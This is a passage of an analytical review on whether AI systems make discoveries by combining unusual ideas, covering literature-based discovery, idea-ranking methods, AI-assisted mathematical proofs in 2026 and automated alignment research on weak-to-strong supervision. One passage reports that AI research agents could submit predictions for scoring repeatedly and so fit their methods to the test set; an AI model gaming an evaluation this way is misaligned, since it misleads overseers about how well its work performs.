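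In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine, and found signs that their research had broadened. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, which was 15.6% above the earlier trend. Papers also became less concentrated in a few topics. This is evidence against scientists all moving to the same subjects, though papers on different topics can still use the same methods and make similar arguments.

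Zheng and colleagues also provide the best evidence on who adopts AI. Scientists whose later papers had the most AI-like text were already working in more fields before 2023 than otherwise similar scientists. The gap widened afterwards, so AI may have helped them branch out, but much of the difference predated 2023. This weakens any comparison between AI-assisted papers and others, including the one in health informatics. Yan and Ni removed this lasting difference by comparing authors with their own earlier work, but their method can't rule out that someone started using AI because they had moved to an unfamiliar subject.

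On the whole, the range of sources that scientists cite hasn't narrowed, which suggests that AI assistance hasn't pushed them strongly towards conventional combinations. But these studies mostly end in 2024 or 2025, and stronger AI could have a different effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Gans in which AI fills gaps between things that scientists already know. In these models, limited AI makes familiar areas easier to study, and scientists do more incremental work. They turn to more novel research only when AI becomes capable enough.

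## Methods that make models search for unusual combinations

Most of the experiments so far let the model choose what to combine. Other methods pick the ideas with a separate program or at random, and use the model only to connect them. Their results suggest that much of a model's tendency towards conventional ideas comes from how people prompt it. But searching for unusual combinations also produces so many bad ones that choosing among them becomes the main problem.

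### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Joining unconnected literatures worked long before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes his steps. Through articles on Raynaud's, he found a few reports that patients' blood was too viscous and their red cells too stiff. He then searched articles on blood that didn't mention Raynaud's and learned that fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. His argument drew on 25 articles about fish oil and 34 about the blood changes, and no citations connected the two groups.

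A small trial supported Swanson. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had tested fish oil in 32 Raynaud's patients and concluded that it "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". According to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without knowing which.

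Researchers have had trouble repeating this success routinely. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* observes that later studies almost always tested their methods by reproducing Swanson's earliest discoveries. This is a weak test because developers who know the answer can adjust a program until it produces that answer.

Fish oil didn't rank first among the suggestions for Raynaud's in either of two studies. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a network of 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms from 12.9 million medical records, linking two terms if they appeared in the same record. Fish oil ranked 1,025th or 1,512th, depending on the formula. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1986. Its trained classifier, together with a restriction on the types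 of term, moved fish oil from 128th to 45th.

The lists are long because almost any two terms share a neighbour. "Blood", for example, appeared in 17.5% of Wren's records. Wren concluded that implied links are extremely abundant and that the hard part is telling which are informative.

### Choosing combinations that few researchers would propose

In *Alien Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used 16,068 papers about language models to try to find combinations of ideas that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of.

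1. A language model summarised each paper and split the summary into short statements, each of which made sense alone. A clustering program then grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms". The average paper contains 3.4 of them.
2. A small network learned to predict a paper's next atom from the earlier ones. The coherence *C* of a set of atoms is the average log-probability that this network gives them, averaged over all the orders they could come in.
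3. A second network learned to match sets of atoms to authors, based on the other atoms those authors had used. The availability *A* of a set is its median similarity to the ten best-matching authors out of 39,791. A low score means that no group of researchers is well placed to propose the combination.
4. A program standardised both scores and ranked every possible set of three atoms by

F = (1 − β) *C* − β *A*

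where β sets how strongly the search avoids available ideas. The team chose β = 0.7. There are 3,353,896 sets of three, and ranking them all took less than 15 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote up the top 300 as research proposals.

One proposal concerns language models that play a character, such as an anxious teenager, and drift back to their usual manner after a few turns. Two of its atoms replace a choice between separate options with an adjustable mixture, so that training can improve the choice in small steps. The third describes a character by personality traits, memories and a style of thinking. The proposal would use training to select the character's words and active memories, then check the result with a psychological questionnaire. It brings a method to a problem that other people work on, as did the surprising papers that Shi and Evans studied. But the first two atoms are nearly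 the same technique, so the proposal combines two ideas rather than three.

For comparison, the team gave Claude and Gemini the full list of atoms and asked for 300 novel and feasible combinations, either in 300 separate requests or in a single one. In the table, a near-duplicate is a combination that shares at least two atoms with another from the same source.

| Source of the 300 combinations | Effective number of distinct ideas | Share with a near-duplicate | Human rating (1 to 5) |
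|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by F | 225 | 51.3% | 4.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one request | 198 | 81.7% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one request | 183 | 94.0% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, separate requests | 97 | 94.0% | 3.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, separate requests | 57 | 96.3% | 4.03 |
| Random choice | 250 | 8.0% | 3.75 |

The two results for Claude are the best evidence here of how much the way people ask affects the variety of ideas. In separate requests, Claude chose sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable concepts inside a model, for 43% of its combinations. In a single request, where it could see its earlier answers, it produced more than three times as many distinct ideas, though most of its combinations still had a near-duplicate. In many of the experiments that found models repetitive, the model couldn't see its earlier answers, which may explain some of the repetition.

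The human ratings are weak evidence of quality, because they cover only ten ideas per source with one review each. Random combinations scored slightly higher than Gemini's, perhaps because Claude wrote up all the ideas and can make almost any combination sound reasonable. The sources differed more clearly when an AI agent tested the same ideas and wrote reports. An AI judge placed the reports from the ranked ideas at the 63rd percentile on average, compared with the 57th for Claude's, the 50th for Gemini's and the 30th for random ones.

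Claude's work moved back towards familiar topics during those experiments. Only two of its ten ideas centred on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but eight of its ten final reports did. None of the ranked ideas shifted towards interpretability.

Artiles and colleagues also tested whether their scores could predict which atoms would appear together in later papers. They rebuilt the system from papers published through 2024, which gave 1,143,135 sets of three atoms, and compared the 10,000 highest-ranked sets with the 2,424 found in papers from 2025. Chance alone would produce about 21 matches. Ranking by coherence alone produced 762. Of these, 29 were strictly novel, meaning that no earlier paper had contained all three atoms, compared with 12 expected by chance. Setting β to 0.4 reduced the total to 453 matches but raised the number of strictly novel ones to 40.

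With β = 0.7, the setting used to generate the 300 proposals, there were only 10 matches, about half as many as expected by chance. The low count is partly intended, since the method avoids what researchers are about to propose. But the test therefore supports a milder setting than the one the team used. The evidence for the proposals themselves comes from the small set of human ratings and from AI judges. The method also draws all its atoms from research on language models, so it can't combine ideas from distant sciences as Swanson did.

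### Connecting things that someone else has chosen

The current version of the paper by Schapiro and colleagues includes KOMBINE, a benchmark that gives a model two unrelated things and asks it to connect them in one of three ways. An association links the two through other things and relations. An analogy describes one using a structure the other already has. For a blend, the model must find a more general structure that fits both and use it to invent a new concept.

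In a test of 35 models and 75 people, the people scored below nearly every model on all three tasks. The models scored 10 to 16 percentage points lower on blends than on associations and analogies, mainly because they had trouble finding the general structure. About one in five of the concepts they invented had properties that another model also came up with. This overlap was more common for blends than for analogies, and among models from the same company.

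These results suggest that models can connect an unusual pair once somebody supplies it. They don't show that models do this better than scientists, because the participants were not a sample of scientists or other specialists. The models also had an advantage in factual knowledge. They named people and places more often than the participants did and used relations such as "studied by", while people preferred everyday objects and relations such as "leads to". A link through a scholar who studied both things is valid, but it may reveal little about the things themselves.

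### The trade-off between novelty and usefulness

The earlier version of the same paper was more pessimistic. It contained the experiment in which small models looked for paths through an artificial network of concepts, with some types of link required and others banned. The novelty of a path was

N = *a* *h* + *b* *S*

where *h* is the number of links, *S* is the average of −log(frequency) over the types of link used, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. In real research, a required link might stand for a proper baseline and a banned one for an unrealistic assumption. As the number of constraints rose, novelty fell relative to that of single-link paths, and it did so for models with 1, 10 and 100 million parameters. Schapiro and colleagues suggested that this might explain why AI research ideas lose their advantage when people carry them out, and they doubted that larger models would escape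 the problem.

Any searcher, however capable, would face part of this trade-off. A new constraint can only rule out paths, so the most novel one left can't be more novel than before. A decline in novelty therefore doesn't by itself show a defect in language models.

The current version uses real concepts instead of the artificial network, and existing models instead of purpose-built ones. Its main text no longer reports the trade-off. This omission doesn't refute the trade-off, but the evidence for it still comes only from very small models.

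Artiles and colleagues found a similar trade-off. As β rose, AI judges rated the proposals more original but less coherent. Average coherence on a five-level scale was 3.44 at β = 0.7 and 2.78 at β = 1, compared with 3.32 for random combinations. Claude had no part in choosing these atoms, so the trade-off comes mostly from the combinations themselves. At most settings, stronger models turned the same atoms into proposals that were both more coherent and more original, which is some evidence against the doubt raised in the earlier paper that better models would help.

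### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Gwern proposes a program that would draw two passages at random from a store of knowledge and ask a model for a deep, non-obvious link between them, such as a problem that both fields face. The program would then prompt a model to score the answer from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good answers would go back into the store, where later draws could pair them with other passages and so build larger combinations. The program would run in the background, as daydreaming does in people.

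Gwern estimates the loop's cost from a guess about the human brain, with an upper limit of about 20 units of background thinking for each unit of ordinary work. The essay also suggests that a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task, which exceeds that limit. Even at 20 times the price, few users would pay for an occasional insight, so Gwern expects AI companies to run the loop themselves and use the results to train cheaper models. Competitors would struggle to copy the insights by questioning those models, because they wouldn't know what to ask.

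Random choice is a poor way to find unusual combinations within a crowded field. Artiles and colleagues found that random sets of atoms were more available, on average, than the ones their method chose, because so many people study language models that somebody already works close to most combinations. In medicine as a whole, by contrast, a random pair of terms would almost always be new but useless. Of the 6.36 billion possible pairs of the 112,805 terms in Wren's network, only 10.9 million, or 0.17%, had ever appeared in the same record.

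### Why the filter becomes the limit

Let *r* be the share of pairs that contain a good idea, *s* the share of good ideas that the filter accepts, and *f* the share of bad ideas that it wrongly accepts. The share of accepted ideas that are good is then

P = *s r* / (*s r* + *f* (1 − *r*))

Nobody knows *r*, so suppose it is one in a million. A search through 100 million pairs would then cover 100 good ideas. A filter that accepts 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones would pass 90 good ideas and a million bad ones. Only about 1 in 11,000 accepted ideas would be good. Searching twice as many pairs would double both numbers and leave that share unchanged.

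Searching 100 million pairs would cost $1 million at an assumed one cent per pair, which might be affordable. Testing the results is much harder. Si and colleagues reported 103 hours per idea, so testing 100 ideas would take one person about five years of full-time work.

A larger search does help somewhat if the filter scores each idea, because a laboratory can then test only the highest-scoring ones. Suppose the scores of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width, with the good ones higher on average. The table shows how many good ideas to expect among the top 100 of the 100 million.

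| How often the judge scores a good idea above a bad one | Good ideas in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| 68% | 0.002 |
| 92% | 0.3 |
| 99% | 7 |
| 99.9% | 32 |

The first row roughly represents current judges. When Artiles and colleagues asked an AI judge and human experts to compare pairs of research reports, the judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and judges of short proposals have often done worse. The result also depends on the assumed *r*. If one pair in a thousand were good, the same judge would put about two good ideas in the top 100.

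Real filters could do worse than the table suggests, because a search this large also finds the bad ideas that a judge is most likely to mistake for good ones. Gwern warns of this problem, and the loop makes it worse because an error that enters the store can then be used in new combinations.

One remedy is to improve the pairs before they reach the filter. Swanson, for example, started from a disease. Fixing one term in this way reduces the search in Wren's network from 6.36 billion pairs to 112,804. The scores for coherence and availability also help. Strictly novel combinations that appeared in a 2025 paper made up 0.12% of all possible sets of three atoms, compared with 0.40% of the shortlist at β = 0.4. But a threefold gain is small if good ideas are one in a million, and a narrower search may exclude the distant connections that Gwern thinks could matter most.

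The other remedy is a filter that almost never accepts a bad idea. A computer can filter formal mathematical proofs this way, so the main limit is the compute needed to generate attempts. Testing Swanson's hypothesis, however, took 32 patients and 17 weeks.

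## What was combined in the discoveries AI made in 2026

Most major discoveries AI made in 2026 were in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof. Mathematicians have traced the ideas behind some of them, and in the best-documented cases the AI combined methods that specialists already knew. Nobody appears to have scored these combinations for atypicality, so the evidence on how unusual they were comes mainly from mathematicians' accounts.

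### How number theory met a problem about points in the plane

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin has shown that δ can be 0.014.

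Nine mathematicians, Sawin among them, then simplified the proof and traced its sources. As Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain, Erdős's grid already relied on number theory. Its points are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two Gaussian factors, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Taking one factor from each pair gives different numbers of the same length:

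(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*

(2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*

The steps (8, 1) and (7, 4) both have length √65. With their rotations and reflections, they give a grid point 16 neighbours at this distance, compared with 8 at distance √5. Including the prime 17 gives 32 neighbours at distance √1105, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 turns all these distances into 1. Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours but also increases the distance, which requires a larger grid, so Erdős gained only a little.

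OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. The simplified proof has four steps:

1. **Count the choices.** In some number systems of degree 2*f* (the Gaussian integers have degree 2), the prime 101 splits into *f* pairs of factors. Taking *k* factors from each pair, in any mixture of its two members, gives (*k* + 1)^*f* possible products.
2. **Turn the products into numbers of length 1.** In these systems, a product of such factors need not correspond to an actual number. The products fall into *h* classes, so at least (*k* + 1)^*f* / *h* of them share a class. Dividing one product in that class by another gives an actual number, and dividing this number by its mirror image gives one of length 1.
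3. **Place the points.** The system's whole numbers, suitably scaled, form a grid in 2*f* dimensions. Projecting a bounded part of the grid onto a plane gives the points. Two points that differ by a number of length 1 are exactly one unit apart.
4. **Limit the costs.** Both *h* and the spacing of the grid depend on the discriminant, a measure of the system's complexity, which can grow fast enough to cancel the gain. A theorem that Golod and Shafarevich proved in the 1960s supplies systems of ever higher degree in which it grows slowly enough for a large *k* to win.

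The number of points is then at most *A*^*f*, and twice the number of unit distances is at least *B*^*f*, where *B* is larger than *A* and neither depends on *f*. The exponent is therefore about log *B* / log *A*. If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02. The constants in the simplified proof give 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed exponent above 1 disproves the conjecture.

### How unusual the combination was

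The proof's main ingredients were years or decades old. Besides the theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, Alon and colleagues credit Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who had used a similar argument about classes for another purpose, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, who had built suitable sequences of number systems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and assumed only two results from earlier research without proving them in Lean: the Golod–Shafarevich theorem and a related estimate by Shafarevich. A separate Lean version relied on the same two results.

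Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, notes that the model's own paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. An index based on pairs of journals in the reference list would therefore have missed part of the combination.

Number theorists had already used the same sequences of number systems to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in high-dimensional spaces. The unusual step was using number systems of ever higher degree for a problem in only two dimensions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, calls the result a natural though highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's own construction. By these accounts, the proof added one surprising link to a familiar starting point, much like the papers that Uzzi and colleagues found most likely to be highly cited. It also applied a method from one field to a problem in another, which Shi and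 Evans found is common in surprising papers.

The link was hard to find partly because few people were looking for it. Bloom writes that a mathematician would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant theory. Even someone who did all this would have had little encouragement. Sawin shows that the most natural generalisation, which keeps the number system fixed while the grid grows, gives exactly Erdős's bound for every system. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried varying the system but kept its degree bounded, because letting the degree grow was "a very scary dynamic". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also says that people would be unlikely to follow such a tedious path without a hint of success.

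Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. This is close to the compression cost that Wen and colleagues measured for language models. His hints include looking for a counterexample, generalising Erdős's grid, and trying systems of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors bounded. "Look for a counterexample" nominally takes one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. But an expert who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false would need −log₂ 0.05, or 4.3 bits. Gowers thinks the full series is fairly short, and shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture by Erdős, though he says he is speculating.

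According to Zhang Jiaxin, Sendhil Mullainathan has a similar view. He considers the result a real conceptual advance, because the model introduced small new abstractions along the way and didn't find the answer by brute force. But he adds that it still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, while Einstein's breakthrough seemed to come from unrelated areas. The contrast is not so sharp, because general relativity also used a geometry that mathematicians had already developed.

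A smaller discovery combined ideas that were closer together. An amateur asked a model about a 60-year-old problem on which, according to the mathematician Terence Tao, everyone had started with the same standard moves. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the model instead used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics. This case is useful for premise 2 because only the formula's use on this problem was new.

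### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of ½. AI first proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1.

That proof was among 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that it would. It partly used techniques from Alexander Dunn, who called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) traces the background to work by Patterson and Heath-Brown in the 1970s and to formulas that Dunn and Radziwiłł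 published in 2024. The formulas concern cubic Gauss sums, which are sums of complex numbers that depend on which remainders on division are cubes.

A shorter proof makes it easier to see how the tools fit together. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, replaces cubes with fourth powers and evaluates one large sum in two ways:

- Poisson summation, a standard method that rewrites a sum in terms of its frequencies, shows that the whole sum is small. Ji applies it twice and uses a symmetry of the Gauss sums in between.
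- Splitting the same sum into parts gives a main term that depends on 1/ζ, where ζ is a close relative of the zeta function. A published bound by de Faveri controls the rest.

The main term must therefore also be small. A zero too far to the right would make 1/ζ infinite at that point, which a small main term rules out. Ji's boundary is 599/600, compared with 7/8 for the stronger of OpenAI's two versions. All these tools belong to number theory, so the proof combined specialities within one field. It is weaker evidence than the Erdős disproof that AI can combine ideas from distant fields.

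On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. After dozens of people compiled the code and several independent programs checked it, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct.

Alpöge's plan was to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. The proof adapts an argument by Stepanov about function fields, where an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis was already a theorem. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, or how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude drew on ideas from the simpler setting to imitate multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric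 function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives this length as about √*x* for a sum over primes up to size *x*. The proof combines these lifts with tools from two other parts of number theory, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, to bound a sum over primes. Standard analysis then turns the bound into a statement about zeros.

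In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tries to measure how broad the proof is. With Claude's help, Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics, then assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed between fields. Both figures were lower for OpenAI's proof about fluid flow and for three theorems that humans had proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

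These figures are a rough guide at best. Zador, who is not a mathematician, assigned steps to fields automatically, using file names and the names of results. The proof directly uses only Lean's standard library, so it has to include background that a human author would cite, which could make it look broader. Alpöge also expects most of the proof to be unnecessary. Even a proof that draws on many fields isn't necessarily atypical, because mathematicians may often combine those same fields.

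Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof didn't need a new type of mathematics, but it is too early to say which of its connections were both new and essential. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

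### Discoveries whose ingredients are less clear

In September, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can produce an infinite speed in a finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. Quanta Magazine reports that a Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the result also started a dispute over how much of the work was human.

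In October, OpenAI published algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Specialists had widely believed that multiplication could not be done in fewer than *n* log *n* steps, as David Harvey, an expert on the problem, explains in a note. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the release in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Nobody appears to have traced the ideas behind these algorithms as Alon and colleagues did for the Erdős disproof, so the algorithms provide little evidence about whether breakthroughs need unusual combinations of ideas.

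The new records for elliptic curves seem to have come more from search than from combining ideas. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. In 2006, Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28, and the AI-assisted searches of 2026 extended the technique he pioneered, which is exploration in Boden's sense.

The most prominent discovery outside mathematics is also the most disputed. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made the first discovery at its new molecular biology laboratory. Agents there read papers and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) ("When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?"), the system had found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme after 21 hours. Anthropic said that nobody had described the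 pattern before, and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

Some biologists objected that Anthropic had exaggerated the finding and that related research already existed. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often easier than discovering what the enzyme does and how to use it. The agents seem to have recognised a pattern because it resembled a famous one, which is closer to analogy than to joining two separate literatures. Until experiments establish what the pattern does, the finding is weak evidence that models can make breakthroughs in biology.

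### Sutton's argument, tested against these cases

In June 2026, Richard Sutton argued that generative AI can't make discoveries if its only training is supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. He thinks discovery requires variation, evaluation and selective retention, and such a model supplies only variation.

One reply is that few leading models fit this description, because developers also reward them for answers a program can check, which makes evaluation part of their training. On this view, the discoveries of 2026 don't contradict Sutton, who accepts systems with a built-in test. But they show that his conclusion applies to much less of current AI than the phrase "generative AI" suggests.

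Another reply is that a model can evaluate its ideas while it generates text, without a separate program. The Erdős disproof supports this. OpenAI says it used a general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no added system for searching through proof strategies. The model produced the mathematics in a single attempt. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, read its reasoning and found that the model went quickly through ideas from many areas, mostly in search of a counterexample, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. This single stretch of text met all three of Sutton's requirements.

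This doesn't show where the model learned to evaluate ideas. It may have learned through reinforcement learning, as Sutton would presumably say, or from the many mathematical arguments in its pretraining text. One could test which by giving the same problem to a model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same amount of computing each time.

A proof checker such as Lean can't have guided the choice of idea in this case, because it checks whether a complete formal proof is valid, not whether an unfinished approach is promising. Sawin's calculation shows how few signs there were along the way that the approach would work. The mathematicians checked the argument after the model had chosen its approach and finished the proof.

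Other systems do more of the evaluation during the search. Earlier in the year, an unreleased version of Claude improved on a long-standing result about the minimum proportion of the zeta function's zeros that must lie on the line in Riemann's hypothesis. Anthropic explains that mathematicians had gradually raised the proven minimum to 41.6%. According to Anthropic's record of the session, one person talked for 54 hours over three days to a coordinating model that did almost no mathematics itself. The coordinator sent written tasks to other instances of the model and usually told them to include a control case, a related function for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to fail. If an argument would also prove the hypothesis for that function, it must contain a mistake, so the instances can test an idea with little work long before anyone has a complete proof.

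In biology, the gap in speed between generating an idea and checking it is much larger. The agents found their pattern in 21 hours, but no program can determine what the enzyme does, and laboratory experiments are slow. If Sutton is right that evaluation is the bottleneck, AI should advance fastest where results are easy to check, and the discoveries of 2026 fit that prediction. They also fit a simpler explanation, that AI companies chose to work on problems whose solutions they could demonstrate.

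### What a posed question and a checkable answer provide

People had already posed all the mathematical problems above. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* notes that Erdős alone left thousands of questions. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on whole lists of problems, some of which they solve. The models generate many attempts and the good ones are easy to select, which is the case in which the argument against language models fails even if both of its premises are true.

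A posed question also supplies one of the two distant ideas to be combined, so the model only has to find the other. Wood believes that a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one. Part of the model's contribution was to work on a question that such a team had no reason to take up.

We can't tell from the successes how often models fail. Wood warns that looking only at the Erdős result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI's 377 results are hard to interpret without knowing how many problems its models attempted. A low success rate wouldn't make any of the proofs less valuable, but it would mean that the models judge their own ideas poorly and that their success depends mainly on checking to filter out the wrong ones.

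Whether AI can choose which questions to ask is still largely untested. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that the scientist's role can now shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. But setting the objective can be the hardest part, and in these cases people did it. Alpöge had also spent years preparing to work on the Riemann hypothesis and chose the approach. Testing models trained only on old text could in principle show whether AI finds questions that scientists later thought important, but these models are still too weak.

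The discoveries also lacked new concepts. Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved Erdős's conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea. Guth and Katz's work, by comparison, brought tools into geometry that solved many further problems. Bloom thinks some geometers will be disappointed by how little they learn from the disproof, though he expects number theorists to try similar constructions elsewhere. The quasi-Riemann proof has already led to follow-up work such as Ji's, which suggests that people can use an AI proof when they can understand it.

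De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, so an unreadable one is an empty triumph. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still prove it. Unreadability matters more for recombination, because other researchers can't combine an idea with their own until someone has extracted it from the code. Mullainathan suggests judging AI systems on how simple their theories are and how much they explain, as well as on accurate predictions. Gowers guesses that models will soon be good at building theories and asking interesting questions. One could test this by publishing a model's conjectures and definitions and seeing whether mathematicians adopt them, but the answer would take years and, unlike a proof checker's result, would depend on human judgement.

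## New ideas in experiments that automate alignment research

Few problems in alignment research have answers that a computer can check as it can check a mathematical proof. In 2026 Anthropic ran two experiments on problems where a program could at least score the results. In both, AI agents that propose, run and analyse their own experiments, called automated alignment researchers, scored higher than human researchers. The agents mostly combined and refined known techniques, and they tended to settle on the same few.

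### A weak model that teaches a stronger one

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, labelled the training examples and made many mistakes. A larger one, Qwen3-4B-Base, had to learn from those labels and from what it already knew. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

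PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that brings it to 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. This makes weak-to-strong supervision an outcome-gradable problem, since a program can score a method without an expert's opinion of the idea behind it.

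Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and shared its findings and code with the others.

The comparison is weak evidence about whether the agents or the two researchers have better ideas. The researchers were tuning old methods, not looking for new ones, and the agents' 800 hours is several times what two people work in a week. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test set.

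Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to mathematical problems and 0.47 on judging code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code.

### What happened without assigned directions

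In the run that reached 0.97, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction. One agent's direction was to use interpretability tools, and another's was to reweight the training data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also ran a team of nine without directions. These agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their final PGR was almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7.

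To track the diversity of ideas, the researchers had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the entropy of the families in use at each moment. The entropy is 3.17 bits if all nine agents work in different families, and 0.76 bits if seven work in one family and two in another. Entropy stayed high in the team with directions but fell sharply in the team without them.

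These agents converged even though they could read one another's findings. Models often repeat themselves when they can't see their earlier answers, but that can't fully explain this convergence. A shared forum may even encourage convergence, since every agent can see which approach is ahead.

More detailed guidance didn't help. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was also skewed towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. An agent with only a vague direction could run a small test first and drop the idea if it failed.

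The main comparison has only one team in each condition, so some of the difference in PGR could be luck. The benefit did not appear in the later experiment, which had more runs.

### Two of the agents' methods, taken apart

One of the most successful methods had a PGR of 0.93. It has five steps:

1. **Read the student's internal activity.** A probe, which is a small classifier, looks for a direction in that activity that separates right verdicts from wrong ones, without using any labels. This technique, Contrast-Consistent Search, comes from interpretability research.
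2. **Reweight the teacher's labels.** Examples on which the probe and the teacher agree count for more, and those on which they disagree count for very little.
3. **Train briefly.** The student makes one ordinary training pass over the reweighted examples.
4. **Improve by trial and error.** An evolution strategy makes small random changes to some of the student's parameters and moves them in whichever direction raises a fitness score.
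5. **Combine 16 versions.** The final prediction averages 16 separately trained students, leaving out the most extreme values.
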